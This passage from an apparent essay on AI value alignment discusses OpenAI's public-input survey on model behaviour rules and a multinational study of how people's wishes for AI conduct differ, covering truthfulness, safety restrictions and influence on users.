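People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and admitting uncertainty. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is hard to interpret because, as OpenAI acknowledges, some of the agreement may come from the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences and not from the document.

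Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed changes. The system could handle far more data, but it missed some things. For example, a researcher reading one conversation inferred that people would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, and the system missed this. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others, and set others aside on principle or because they were impractical. Clarifying a rule was easier than changing one, and the rules that app developers and users cannot override were the least likely to change.

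OpenAI's reasons for holding back mostly concern effects that a participant could not see from a single conversation. Someone judging one piece of political writing has no reason to think about a campaign that sends a different version to every voter. Participants judged erotica without having to weigh children's safety or the risk that users would become emotionally dependent. Jaques objected to the Moral Machine on similar grounds.

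The survey therefore served the matching aim only partly, because OpenAI then corrected the results. The procedure resembles CREP, in which policymakers screen public preferences before acting on them. But CREP's policymakers are supposed to represent the public and to test preferences against several moral theories, whereas OpenAI's reviewers also considered its product plans. OpenAI also didn't show participants the final proposals, so it does not know whether participants would have recognised the proposals as their own.

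### How far people's wishes differ

Both projects looked for rules that most people could accept. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale investigated how much people agree. They analysed descriptions of how an AI should behave, each a few sentences long, from 1,500 English-speaking people across 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because people wrote whatever came to mind. Nobody in the survey asked for an untruthful AI, and the 51% who did not mention truthfulness would presumably have supported it if asked. Better evidence of disagreement is that people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side of an argument so that they could decide for themselves, and some wanted facts that others would find offensive. A developer who trains a model to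 be "truthful" has to choose among these meanings, and a rater who picks the better of two replies does not reveal which one they had in mind.

People disagreed on a few questions. Of those who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of those who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% wanted them and 23% objected, often calling them censorship. Sorting the answers into categories involved some guesswork, since two people coding the same answers agreed only moderately, but coding alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

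Respondents agreed more that an AI should not try to influence its users, and 18% specifically asked it not to. Many wanted to hear the facts and make their own decisions. This is a problem for the aim of correcting people's moral judgements, because a model cannot do that without influencing them. These respondents would probably accept a model that offered facts or arguments they had overlooked, but probably not one that praised one choice and criticised another, as Peterson found models doing.

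People often wanted an AI to avoid something by default but do it on request, which they cannot express by simply choosing between two replies. OpenAI hopes to handle some of the variety in people's wishes with personal settings, and perhaps with several sets of defaults that reflect different values. This should work for tone and for advice about a user's own life, but it would not help a kidney exchange, where two patients with different values may be waiting for the same kidney.
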